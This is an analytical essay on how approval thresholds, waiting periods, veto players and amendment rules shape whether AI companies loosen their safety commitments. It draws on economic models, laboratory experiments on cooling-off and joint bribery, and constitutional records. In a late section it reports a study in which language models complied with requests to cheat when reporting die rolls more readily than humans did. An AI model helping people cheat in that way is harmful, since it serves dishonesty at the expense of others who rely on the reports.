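An approver can count everybody's harm and still be impatient. That approver would make the same comparisons as the developer in the first row, and would also need a waiting period. An approver who counts the harm but none of the gain would refuse even a change that did 1 unit of harm and 100 units of good.

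More generally, let *G* be the gain, *H* the later harm, and *b* the weight on later effects, which is less than 1. An impatient developer that bears all the harm makes an immediate change if *G* is greater than *bH*. If it has to wait, it compares *bG* with *bH*, so it makes the change only if *G* is greater than *H*. The wait therefore alters the decision only when *G* is between *bH* and *H*, which is between 7.5 and 15 in this example. A change with a gain of 20 and a harm of 15 would go ahead either way, but the developer would get the benefit later.

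The result depends on people discounting everything that is not immediate by the same amount. Suppose instead that the developer halves the value of an effect for each month of delay, and that the harm always comes a month after the gain. Without a waiting period, it compares a gain of 10 with a harm of 7.5. With a one-month wait, both are halved again, to 5 and 3.75. It loosens the promise in both cases. A developer that discounts the future at a steady rate will not change its mind because of a wait.

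To correct present bias, the company also has to make its final decision while the benefit is still in the future. In the example, the board does this by approving the change before the wait. If the board instead announces a proposal, waits thirty days and then votes on a change with immediate effect, the gain is immediate when it votes. The comparison is again 10 against 7.5, and the company drops the promise. A wait before the vote could still help in other ways, by letting anger or panic fade or giving critics time to find a mistake.

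By the same reasoning, a delay can help a company adopt a stricter rule. Suppose a new test costs 10 now and prevents 15 units of harm later. An impatient developer that bears all the harm but counts future effects at half their value will reject the test today, because 10 is more than 7.5. It may agree to a test that starts next year, because it then counts the cost as 5, which is less than 7.5.

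### What three approvers catch

A second set of calculations concerns mistakes. Suppose a company sends each proposed change to three approvers, who must all agree, and each has a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a bad change. If they judge independently, the chance that all three pass it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single approver.

The benefit of multiple approvers comes mostly from their independence. If the three approvers share one judgement half the time, perhaps because they have all read the same summary, and otherwise judge independently, the chance that they pass a bad change is half of 30 per cent plus half of 2.7 per cent, or about 16 per cent. NASA's tiers of approval before the Challenger launch had this weakness, because officials at the top relied on accounts from people who wanted to go ahead.

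Requiring more approvers also blocks more good changes. If each approver passes a good change with probability 0.9, three independent approvers all pass it with probability 0.729. They therefore block about 27 per cent of good changes, including some that would have repaired a broken test.

| Approvers, all of whom must agree | Bad changes passed, if independent | Bad changes passed, if they share a judgement half the time | Good changes blocked, if independent |
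|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 41% |

When the approvers share a judgement half the time, adding more of them cannot bring the failure rate below 15 per cent. Giving each of the three existing approvers a separate source of information would work better. Adding two more independent approvers would slightly reduce the number of bad changes, but would also block another 14 in every 100 good ones.

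Approvers may also become less careful when they know that others will check. If one approver working alone passes 30 per cent of bad changes, three independent approvers would be no better if each passed about 67 per cent, because all three would then pass about 30 per cent (0.67 cubed). Finding out whether people relax that much requires experiments.

Repeatedly resubmitting a rejected change also makes approval less effective. If a company proposes the same bad change every month, and three independent approvers judge it afresh each time, the chance that it passes at least once in a year is 1 − 0.973¹², or about 28 per cent. A rule against resubmitting a rejected change within a year would remove most of that risk, but it would also delay good changes that the approvers had rejected by mistake.

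### Approvers who want different things

The probabilities above assume approvers who want the same outcome but may misjudge a proposal. Approvers can also disagree about what the rule should be. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) argues in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players rises, as their preferences diverge, and as the members of each collective veto player, such as a party, agree more with one another.

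Adding an approver does not always make change harder. Suppose a company's rule requires 60 days of testing before release, and each approver prefers whichever length is closer to their own ideal. The chief executive's ideal is 20 days, so she would accept any shorter test. The head of safety's ideal is 50 days, so he or she would accept anything between 40 and 60. If both must agree, they can shorten the test to any length in that range. A third approver whose ideal is 30 days would also accept any of those lengths, so requiring that person's approval would not make the rule harder to change.

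Now the company also gives a veto to its chief lawyer, who would like 35 days. He would accept anything between 10 and 60 days, which includes every change the other two could agree on, so his veto makes no difference. But an outside director whose ideal is 58 days would accept only 56 to 60 days, and one who wanted 60 days or more would refuse to shorten the test at all.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) proves the absorption rule for any number of issues. Under this rule, a new approver whose preferences lie within the range of the existing approvers' preferences will not block any change that the existing approvers all prefer. The reason is easiest to see on a map where each point is a possible policy, and each approver stands at the policy they like best and prefers policies closer to it. If all the existing approvers prefer a new policy to the current one, but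 a newcomer prefers the current one, then a line midway between the two policies has all the existing approvers on one side and the newcomer on the other. The newcomer must therefore be outside the area that the existing approvers surround.

In France, the president can refuse to sign government decrees called ordinances. Tsebelis explains that this veto matters only when the president and the parliamentary majority are from opposing sides. Requiring several signatures can therefore provide less protection than it seems to. A company could require consent from its chief executive, head of product and head of sales, and still have the equivalent of one approver if all three wanted the same early launch.

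Absorption, however, depends only on what approvers want, not on what they know. The chief lawyer in the example might notice that a proposed change breaks a contract, even though he would otherwise have agreed to it. An approver with the same aims as the others can still catch mistakes if he looks at the evidence himself. But the company needs an approver with different aims to protect against a conflict of interest.

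Changing the number of veto players can have large effects. For years, governments in what became the European Union normally took decisions unanimously, so each had a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, which does not require unanimity. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. Whether that counts as progress or erosion depends on what one thinks of the old rules. Tsebelis likewise notes that stability is welcome only to people who like the current policy. If a company's rule is already too weak, extra veto players will make it harder to strengthen.

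Political scientists often conclude that more veto players make a government better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, notes that the predominant view assumes this trade-off. A company could avoid part of the trade-off by requiring several approvals to loosen a safety rule but only one to tighten it, although people may disagree about whether a complicated revision loosens or tightens the rule.

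### How much agreement is worth having

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they answered by weighing two costs against each other.

The first is the cost that other people's decisions impose on an individual, which they called an external cost. They imagined a town where any resident could order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident would get the full benefit of a smooth road outside their house but pay only a small share of the bill, so the town would spend too much on roads. If two residents had to agree, fewer orders would go through, and the external cost would keep falling as more residents were required to agree. It would reach zero if everybody had to agree, since nobody would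 consent to a decision that left them worse off.

The second is the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rises with the number of people who must consent, and especially fast near unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten, its supporters can ignore a member who demands too much and ask somebody else, but if it needs all ten, any member can hold out for a reward. In a company, a research director whose signature is essential might refuse to approve a harmless correction until her team gets more computing power.

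The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. In a later chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort. Because agreement does take time and effort, they expect people to demand near-unanimity only where a bad decision could seriously harm them. Their example is changing the permitted use of land, which may require near-consensus among the neighbours. By the same logic, a company might require more approvers to change its weapons test than to change its reporting schedule.

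Approvers' mistakes create a similar trade-off. If only two of the three independent approvers have to agree, they pass 21.6 per cent of bad changes and block 2.8 per cent of good ones. Requiring all three to agree lowers the first figure to 2.7 per cent but raises the second to 27.1 per cent. When good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring all three is better only if passing a bad change does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as blocking a good one. This condition is easy to meet for a rule against helping people make biological weapons, where one bad change could kill many people, but harder to meet for a rule about the format of a report.

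This reasoning has a gap when applied to AI, because unanimity removes external costs only for people who have a vote. A company's directors could agree unanimously to a change that benefits them all and endangers people who have never heard of the company. No approval threshold, however high, gives those people a say unless an approver represents them.

### Changing the rule for making changes

An amendment procedure is itself a rule, so somebody may want to amend it. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought this led to a contradiction. Suber (1990) sets out and extends Ross's argument in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*.

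Ross argued that a constitution's amendment clause cannot validly change itself. For example, a constitution's only amendment clause might make a change valid if and only if three-quarters of the states approve it. The states then use this clause to replace it with one that is identical except for a two-thirds threshold. The new clause gets its authority from the old one, and Ross treated this as a logical argument, with the old clause as a premise and the new clause's validity as the conclusion. The conclusion contradicts the premise, because the two clauses cannot both state the only valid way to amend the constitution.

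In *Self-Application*, a chapter of the book, Suber answers on Ross's behalf that the argument is not repaired by the fact that the two clauses are never in force at the same time, because it still needs the old clause as a premise to establish the new one. Yet self-amendment happens often. When Suber wrote, 47 American states had changed the amendment clauses of their constitutions, and no court had struck down any of these changes as contradictory. Suber concludes that the logical problem is real but legally irrelevant, because law is whatever people accept as law.

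Suber takes a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that matters more for a company than the philosophical puzzle does. An unlimited power to make rules may be "self-embracing", which means its holder can use it to limit the power permanently, or "continuing", which means its holder can never give any of it up. A board with a continuing power over company policy can adopt a thirty-day wait, but it can also repeal the wait whenever it likes. To bind itself, the board would have to give somebody else a say, for instance through a contract or a law.

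In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it under the existing procedure. They give an example from California, where certain school bonds and taxes needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters reduced it to 55 per cent by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4 per cent of the vote. The proposition would have failed if it had needed either two-thirds or 55 per cent. The voting requirement that protects Israel's law on Jerusalem has the same weakness, as does any waiting period that a board can abolish with immediate effect.

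Requiring a higher threshold for amendments helps, but it does not always make the arrangement stable. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, a group of 16 takes ordinary decisions by majority (nine votes) and needs two-thirds to change that rule. Five cautious members each have a 1 per cent probability of supporting a future proposal, while the other eleven each have a 99 per cent probability.

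None of the eleven knows yet what the next proposal will be. If exactly six people support it, they will almost certainly all come from the eleven, so each of the eleven has about a six-in-eleven chance of being a supporter. That is more than half, so each wants six votes to be enough. If only five people support it, the chance is less than half, and each would rather the proposal failed. All eleven therefore prefer a threshold of six to one of nine, and since they make up more than two-thirds of the 16, they have the votes to lower it.

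A company could end up in the same position if most of its directors expected to favour looser rules in future. They might lower the threshold long before any particular rule was in dispute. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity, but a unanimity requirement gives every member a veto over reform and creates the bargaining problems that Buchanan and Tullock described. Barberà and Jackson also say that they are studying which rules last, and that a lasting rule need not be a good one.

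### What the models leave out

The models all assume that everyone knows what a change will do. In the present-bias example, the developer knows that the harm will be 15 units. People at real companies disagree about whether there will be any harm, and someone who wants to launch can sincerely estimate it at 5. A waiting period would not stop that person, because the gain of 10 exceeds the estimated harm even when both lie in the future. It would help only if someone used the time to improve the estimate.

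The models also treat the approvers as fixed. Barberà and Jackson assume a stable population of voters, and Tsebelis counts the veto players who hold office at a given time. But an approver the chief executive can dismiss may agree to a change she would block if her job were secure.

The most serious omission is the workaround, since most of these models include only one route to a looser rule. In a case Tsebelis describes, President François Mitterrand refused to sign a right-wing government's ordinances, so the government's majority in parliament introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which did not need his consent. The number of veto players protecting a rule is therefore the number on the easiest route, which for a company may be a waiver that needs only one signature.

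With the earlier numbers, loosening the promise at once appears to be worth 10 − 7.5, or 2.5 units, to the impatient developer that bears all the harm. A waiting period blocks an immediate amendment, but a waiver for this one model would bring the same benefit today. The developer will therefore sign the waiver unless it expects a penalty of more than 2.5 units, such as lost trust or a fine. It counts a later penalty at half its value, so that penalty would have to exceed 5 units. For the developer that bears only a fifth of the harm, an immediate waiver is worth 8.5 units, and a later penalty would have to exceed 17.

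Making the formal procedure stricter does not stop bad changes that are approved by waiver. Suppose people who want a bad change use the formal procedure 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ask one manager for a waiver. Three independent approvers let through 2.7 per cent of the bad changes they review, and the manager lets through 30 per cent. About 8 per cent of bad changes then succeed. Using five approvers would lower this only to about 6 per cent, and it would rise above 8 per cent again if the extra trouble led people to seek waivers 30 per cent of the time.

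Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies could also become a workaround if the people who want to change a rule decide what counts as an emergency. But they also recommended that rules be simple and easy to understand, so that everybody can see when a policymaker departs from them. That advice applies to waivers and convenient readings of a rule, which do a company little harm if nobody notices them. "We will not release a model before an outside laboratory has published its test results" is easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" testing, and an employee or a journalist could point out a breach on launch day.

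## What experiments show about waiting and about shared approval

A model can show that a wait would help an impatient decision-maker, but only evidence about real people can show whether waiting changes their decisions. Researchers have made people wait before deciding whether to turn down money, studied the effects of handgun waiting periods in American states, and given pairs of people a joint veto over a bribe. Waiting changes some decisions, mainly when it comes before the act and the motive is likely to fade. Shared approval has done worse, and in some laboratory tests two people with a veto behaved less honestly than one person alone.

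### Waiting before an answer

The ultimatum game is a common test of how anger affects decisions. One person proposes how to divide 10 euros, and a second person accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people usually refuse 1 or 2 euros, apparently because an unfair offer makes them angry.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran this game with 168 students at Maastricht University. Every responder saw the offer immediately. Half of them answered at once and then filled in a questionnaire, while the other half filled in the questionnaire first and so answered about ten minutes later. Without the delay, nobody accepted 1 euro and 16 per cent accepted 2 euros. With the delay, 66 per cent accepted 1 euro and 75 per cent accepted 2 euros. The questionnaire's topic, which was favourite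 colours, reasoning puzzles or social justice, made no difference. Each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers, so the percentages are imprecise.

A longer wait had a smaller effect in a larger experiment. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people to play online. The proposer could offer an even split or keep 8 of the 10 units. Responders gave an answer, then learned they could change it, and received an email 24 hours later asking for a final decision. Refusals of the unfair offer fell from 31 to 23 out of 112 when each unit was a ticket in a lottery for 500-euro prizes, but only from 40 to 37 out of 94 when each unit was a euro in cash.

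Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people feel a lot is at stake. The evidence for this is fairly thin. In the lottery version, 11 people switched from refusing to accepting and three switched the other way. This result is statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. A test for change in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Also, nobody got a second chance without the wait, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

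The two experiments also differed in when the wait began. Grimm and Mengel's responders waited before answering, while Oechssler and colleagues' responders had already answered and may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. This could explain why ten minutes seemed to have more effect than a day. If so, a company's directors should wait before holding even a provisional vote, because voting may make them less willing to change their minds. The present-bias calculation, by contrast, favoured voting before the wait. A company could get both advantages by having its directors read a proposal, wait, vote, and then wait again before the change takes effect.

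In both games the impulsive act was to refuse, which meant giving up money to punish unfairness. Fewer people did this after a delay. A waiting period at an AI company could therefore weaken the resolve of a rule's defenders as well as its opponents. An engineer who would resign on the day the company announced it was loosening a safety promise might be used to the idea a month later.

People who know about the wait can also exploit it. Given how Grimm and Mengel's responders behaved, a proposer would have earned most by offering 5 euros if responders answered at once, but only 1 euro if they answered after the delay. An executive who expects objections to fade might similarly propose a larger cut to a rule.

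### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting the gun. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) tracked every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. It compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states, adjusting for factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age. It estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent.

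States choose their own laws, so the ones that adopted a wait may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Luca and colleagues therefore also looked at a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from 1994 to 1998 while police carried out background checks. The law created a waiting period in 19 states that had not chosen one. The estimate was again 17 per cent. The law also introduced background checks in some states, and the researchers tried to separate their effect statistically from that of the wait.

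A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), did not reproduce the result for homicides. It estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after each took effect. For waiting periods, the best estimate was a 1 per cent fall in gun homicides, with a 95 per cent range from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise, which excludes the 17 per cent reduction. For all gun deaths together, the best estimate was a 5 per cent fall, but the range also included zero.

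Sources also disagree about whether waiting periods reduce gun suicides. Luca and colleagues found a reduction of 7 to 11 per cent, but it did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarises the research as suggesting that waits may reduce gun suicides, with only limited evidence for homicides. It adds that waits of two to seven days seemed the most effective, which does not support the idea that longer waits are always better.

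If handgun waits do save lives, the most obvious reason is that rage and despair often pass within days, so buyers may change their minds before the wait ends. The earlier calculation, in which a wait could not stop a developer that bore only a fifth of the harm, assumed that the developer would not change its mind.

Luca and colleagues also checked whether people who had to wait for a handgun turned to other weapons. They found no significant change in killings without guns, which suggests that people did not. For suicide, however, some of their estimates suggested that people partly switched to other methods. An AI company under a thirty-day wait could easily get around it with a waiver.

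### A right to undo the decision

Many consumer laws let a purchase go ahead and give the buyer a few days to cancel it. In the United States, buyers can cancel certain contracts within three days, including many they make with salespeople in their homes. Legislators hoped buyers would recover from a hard sell and change their minds.

Buyers rarely use their right to cancel a purchase during a cooling-off period. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), researchers telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 155 of those that answered gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Of these 155, 35 per cent said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said that fewer than 1 per cent did. The figures are sellers' own estimates, and only about a tenth of the businesses agreed to take part, but an earlier survey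 of consumers had a similar result. In 1981, researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission questioned more than 1,400 people, many of whom had recently made a purchase that they could have cancelled, and found that none had done so.

Some of those buyers had no reason to cancel. Only 28 in the 1981 survey were less than very satisfied with what they had bought. Others could not judge their purchase in time, because about 82 per cent received their goods after the three days had run out. A company could make the same mistake by giving its board thirty days to reverse a loosened rule when the effects would take six months to appear.

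A right to cancel might also improve sellers' behaviour even if no one uses it. Sovern raised this possibility in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), although he had argued in his earlier article that sellers have little to fear from a right that hardly anyone exercises.

How buyers learn about their right to cancel seems to matter. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53 per cent said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller who did not mention it aloud explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research at Deakin University in Australia in which customers with a cooling-off right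 did not change their minds even when the alternative was better. About 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

The important difference between these rights and a handgun wait is that a buyer who does nothing during a cooling-off period keeps the contract, while a handgun buyer who doesn't come back gets no gun. Suppose the developer's board loosens its testing promise with immediate effect but can reverse the decision for thirty days. The new model goes on sale, customers build products on it, and reversing the decision becomes more expensive every day. If the change instead takes effect after thirty days, the old promise still applies while people look for problems. The board could go further and let the change lapse unless it votes for it again at the end of the wait, as parliaments in Italy and Jamaica must for constitutional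 amendments. Somebody would then have to ask the directors whether they still want the change, as Harrison's sellers did.

### Two officials and one bribe

Banks, governments and companies often require at least two people to approve an important decision. Anti-corruption bodies widely recommend this rule, known as the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports an experiment with 192 participants in Munich in which the four-eyes principle made corruption more common.

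In his game, one player could send a bribe to an official, who could reject it or accept it and receive three times the amount. An official who accepted then decided whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. Each group played ten rounds together. Some officials decided alone and others in pairs, where a corrupt deal went through only if both members agreed.

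Single officials completed a corrupt deal in 25 per cent of cases. Pairs did so in 47 per cent when each member received as much as a single official, and in 42 per cent when they had to share the bribe. If the two officials had decided independently, the second veto could only have made deals rarer.

Schikora's explanation is that the pairs were better at making money. In a single round, an official does best by taking the bribe and skipping the favour. But a briber who gets nothing may stop paying, so an official earns more over ten rounds by delivering. Pairs were apparently quicker to see this. In their messages, arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public. The veto failed because refusing a deal cost both officials money, so neither had much reason to use it. Tsebelis's absorption rule implies that a second approver with the same aims adds no protection, but in this game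 adding one made the outcome worse.

The procedure for handling disagreement may have contributed. Each official first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute before a last vote. An official who wanted to refuse therefore had to refuse three times. A company has much the same arrangement if it asks its approvers to vote privately but then lets the chief executive talk to anyone who said no.

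*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper, describes a small experiment at the University of Passau that isolated the effect of talking. The 177 participants played a simpler bribery game in which two officials always had to agree, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. The chat hardly affected how often an individual official accepted a bribe (50 per cent of the time without it, 52 per cent with it), but it greatly increased how often the two agreed.

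| What the two officials did | Without talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted the bribe | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused it | 25% | 38% |
| They disagreed, so the bribe failed | 50% | 21% |

When the officials did not talk, they behaved like the independent approvers in the earlier calculations, with both accepting 25 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5). After talking, both accepted 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent if they had stayed independent. The calculation gives 41 per cent for approvers who share one judgement about 56 per cent of the time.

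Horten paid participants in snacks, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the results fit a wider pattern. Horten describes another experiment, in China and Germany, in which groups of three could talk and shared decisions again failed to reduce corruption. In a further experiment, pairs who had to agree before paying a bribe but could not communicate paid fewer bribes than single players when the game was repeated, but not when it was played once. *Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption* (Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues, 2023) reports two more experiments in which talking made partners more dishonest.

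Approvers of a real rule change need to talk, because one may know something the others have missed. A company could let them put written questions to each other and to the people proposing the change, and then hold a single private vote that is final.

### Sharing a lie and sharing the blame

Weisel and Shalvi's *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015) shows that a shared reward can lead partners to lie together. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Honest pairs would match in about one round in six, but the pairs reported matches in about four-fifths of rounds. People who played both parts alone also lied, though less often. Lying fell when the researchers changed the payments so that the partners no longer gained equally.

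*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of many such experiments, with nearly 11,000 participants in total. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. That is a reason to worry about permanent approval committees. But people lied less when their lies harmed a third party. In many of these games, only the researchers lose money when participants lie, so the results may overstate how readily a safety committee would approve something dangerous.

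Sharing the blame may be part of the attraction. In *Easier Together* (2024), Yuliet Verbel compared bribery, which takes two people, with embezzlement, which takes one, in games where the possible outcomes were the same. Participants were more willing to take part in bribery, which Verbel attributes to their making the decision jointly.

Psychologists call this weakening of each person's sense of duty the diffusion of responsibility. It can also affect people who have nothing to gain. Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes an experiment in which students heard, over an intercom, someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others could hear it. An approver may likewise skim a document because two colleagues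 will also read it, and they may be skimming it for the same reason.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of this practice and found too little good evidence to say that it prevents more errors than a single check. For *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital. The rules required a double check for about 3,500 of those doses, and nurses usually carried one out, but the second nurse worked independently in only about 1 per cent of cases. Usually the first nurse shared the answer and the second confirmed it. These checks made little difference to the number of errors.

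Two people checked, as the hospital's rule required. For a second approver to make their own judgement rather than just sign, a company would have to withhold the first approver's conclusion from them and give them the test results instead of a summary.

Weisel and Shalvi's results suggest also separating the approvers' rewards. A safety reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date is in much the same position as Schikora's second official. If the reviewer's pay did not depend on the launch, they could refuse without losing money.

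A company can also name one person who must answer for the decision. The students who thought they were the only listeners were in effect in this position, and most of them went for help. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for independence, because going for help is different from blocking a colleague's plan. The other approvers can keep their vetoes when one person is named. Each approver could be responsible for a different question, such as whether the test works or whether the change breaks a contract, and sign a written answer to it.

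### An AI system as the second approver

AI companies can now ask a model to review a proposed change, so it matters whether a person and an AI system check each other better than two people do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on joint human and AI decisions. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two did alone. They tended to do better together than either did alone only when the person was the better of the two, perhaps because people could then tell when to ignore the AI system. Most of these experiments measured accuracy on tasks such as classifying images, and the AI systems they used are now old.

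An approver must also be willing to refuse. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues let people have a human or a machine report their die rolls for money. When people asked for outright cheating, human agents refused much more often than language models did. People also cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal, such as making more profit, than when they reported the rolls themselves. Newer models may refuse more often. But a developer that uses its own model as an approver also controls that model's training and instructions, so the model's approval cannot protect a rule from the developer. The model could still catch mistakes, for example by comparing the old and new texts and listing every weakened commitment.

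### From a laboratory to a company

Most participants in these studies acted as individuals and made a single choice or played for less than two hours. At AI companies, many people are involved in changing the rules, and they do it over weeks or months under continuing pressure from investors and rivals. Waiting is therefore probably less effective there than in the ultimatum games. After thirty days, the developer with the late biological-weapons test might well have stopped worrying about its rival's Tuesday launch, but another rival may have announced something by then. A wait helps with panic over a single launch, but the developer will still want to move faster when it ends.

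Organisations may also use a waiting period better than individuals do. A company that publishes a proposed change can hear from its own engineers, outside scientists and regulators before the month is over, whereas a student who spent the wait filling in a questionnaire learned nothing new about the offer. None of the waiting experiments measured the benefit of new information, which may matter more to a company than time to calm down.

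The bribery games also differ from company decisions in that everyone in them could see which choice harmed the public. Directors who loosen a safety rule often believe it is too strict, and they may be right. The hospital studies come closer to that situation, since the nurses were trying to avoid errors. But the nurses had a correct dose to compare with, whereas a board may not know for years whether it approved a bad change.

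A large AI company could run more relevant experiments on itself. Every year it makes many small changes to internal rules, such as those on who may access a system or how long staff must keep test records. It could randomly assign half of the proposed changes to approvers who vote separately and half to approvers who meet first. It could also randomly assign half to a two-week wait. Reviewers who did not know which procedure each proposal had gone through could later judge which changes were mistakes. The company would also have to count waivers, in case the stricter procedure had just led people to bypass it.

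## What the records of constitutions, budget rules and software-enforced delays show

Some countries have kept the same constitutional amendment procedure for more than a century, and governments have lived for decades with budget rules they wrote themselves. These records cover much longer periods than experiments, which can follow people for an hour or a day. More recently, organisations that run on blockchains (shared ledgers kept by many computers) have built waiting periods into their software. Together, the records suggest that demanding approval requirements make formal changes rarer, at least where people feel bound by the text. But a broad coalition in a hurry can meet a high threshold within weeks, and people who cannot rewrite a rule often get around it.

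### Scoring an amendment procedure

Counting amendments is a poor way to measure how hard a constitution is to change. As Pew Research Center explains in *Methodology* (2026), some countries revise the whole document at once, and a single amendment can contain many changes. A country may also rarely amend its constitution because people are satisfied with it. Researchers therefore try to score the amendment procedure instead.

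The political scientist Donald Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, measured how hard it is to amend the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries by giving points to each required step and adding them up. A simple majority in a parliament with one chamber counts as 0.5 points, three-fifths majorities in two chambers as 1.25, and a referendum as a further 1.5. Lutz found that constitutions with lower scores tended to change more often, as did longer ones, which contain more provisions that can go out of date. Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applies a version of his system to 106 democracies. The United States scores 5.10, the second highest after Micronesia, and Sweden scores 0.75, the third lowest.

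George Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts that change is harder when it needs more approvers with different aims. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) built another index, which adds up the share of votes needed in each elected body to amend the constitution. A simple majority counts as 0.5 and a two-thirds majority as 0.67. A second vote after an election counts in full, because the new parliament may disagree with the old one. A second chamber adds more to the score if its party composition differs more from that of the first. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers, and the difference between them raises its score from 0.67 to about 0.85. Tsebelis then adds 0.01 because Germany requires two-thirds of all members, not just those present.

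| Country | Score on Pew's version of Lutz's scale | Score on Tsebelis's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.75 | about 1.00, by his method |
| Germany | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| Greece | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Sweden's constitution is easier to amend than Germany's on one scale and harder on the other. Sweden requires only simple majorities, but in two parliaments with an election in between, and the scales weight that election differently. Neither scale measures the effect of a waiting period on its own. Tsebelis adds 0.01 for a delay between votes, the same as for a quorum requirement, but he assumed that figure before looking at any amendments.

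### Rules or habits

*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), by the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg and the political scientist James Melton, examined 790 current and past constitutions and found that none of its measures of the formal amendment procedure reliably predicted how often a country amended its constitution. Some measures had the opposite of the expected relationship. For example, constitutions that required votes in more than one parliamentary session, which usually involves a wait, had slightly more amendments than others.

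Ginsburg and Melton found a better predictor in what they call amendment culture, a society's shared attitudes towards changing its constitution. They had no survey of those attitudes for hundreds of constitutions, so they used how often each country had amended its previous constitution. Countries that had amended their old constitution often tended to amend the new one often too.

That measure may reflect rules as well as attitudes. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so by this measure the United States has an extremely rigid culture, as the legal scholar Richard Albert notes in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state, which may be enough to explain why they never changed. Tsebelis found that most democracies that replaced their constitutions kept an equally strict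 amendment procedure. A country's old amendment rate can therefore predict its new one simply because the procedure is the same. Including the old rate in the calculation also tends to hide any effect of the current procedure.

Tsebelis tested his own index on 94 democracies and found that countries with stricter amendment procedures amended their constitutions less often. An increase of one standard deviation in strictness was associated with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in the amendment rate. If strictness is the only explanatory factor considered, a relationship of that size accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation between countries, so most of the variation has other causes.

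*Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter of Tsebelis's 2025 book *Changing the Rules*, extends the test to 103 democracies. By its estimates, a country with an average rigidity score of 0.88 amends its constitution in about one year out of four. Adding a referendum to the procedure would raise the score by 0.5 and reduce the rate to about one year in nine. Most countries with strict procedures have few amendments, while the number varies widely among countries with easy procedures, because an easy procedure allows amendments without causing them.

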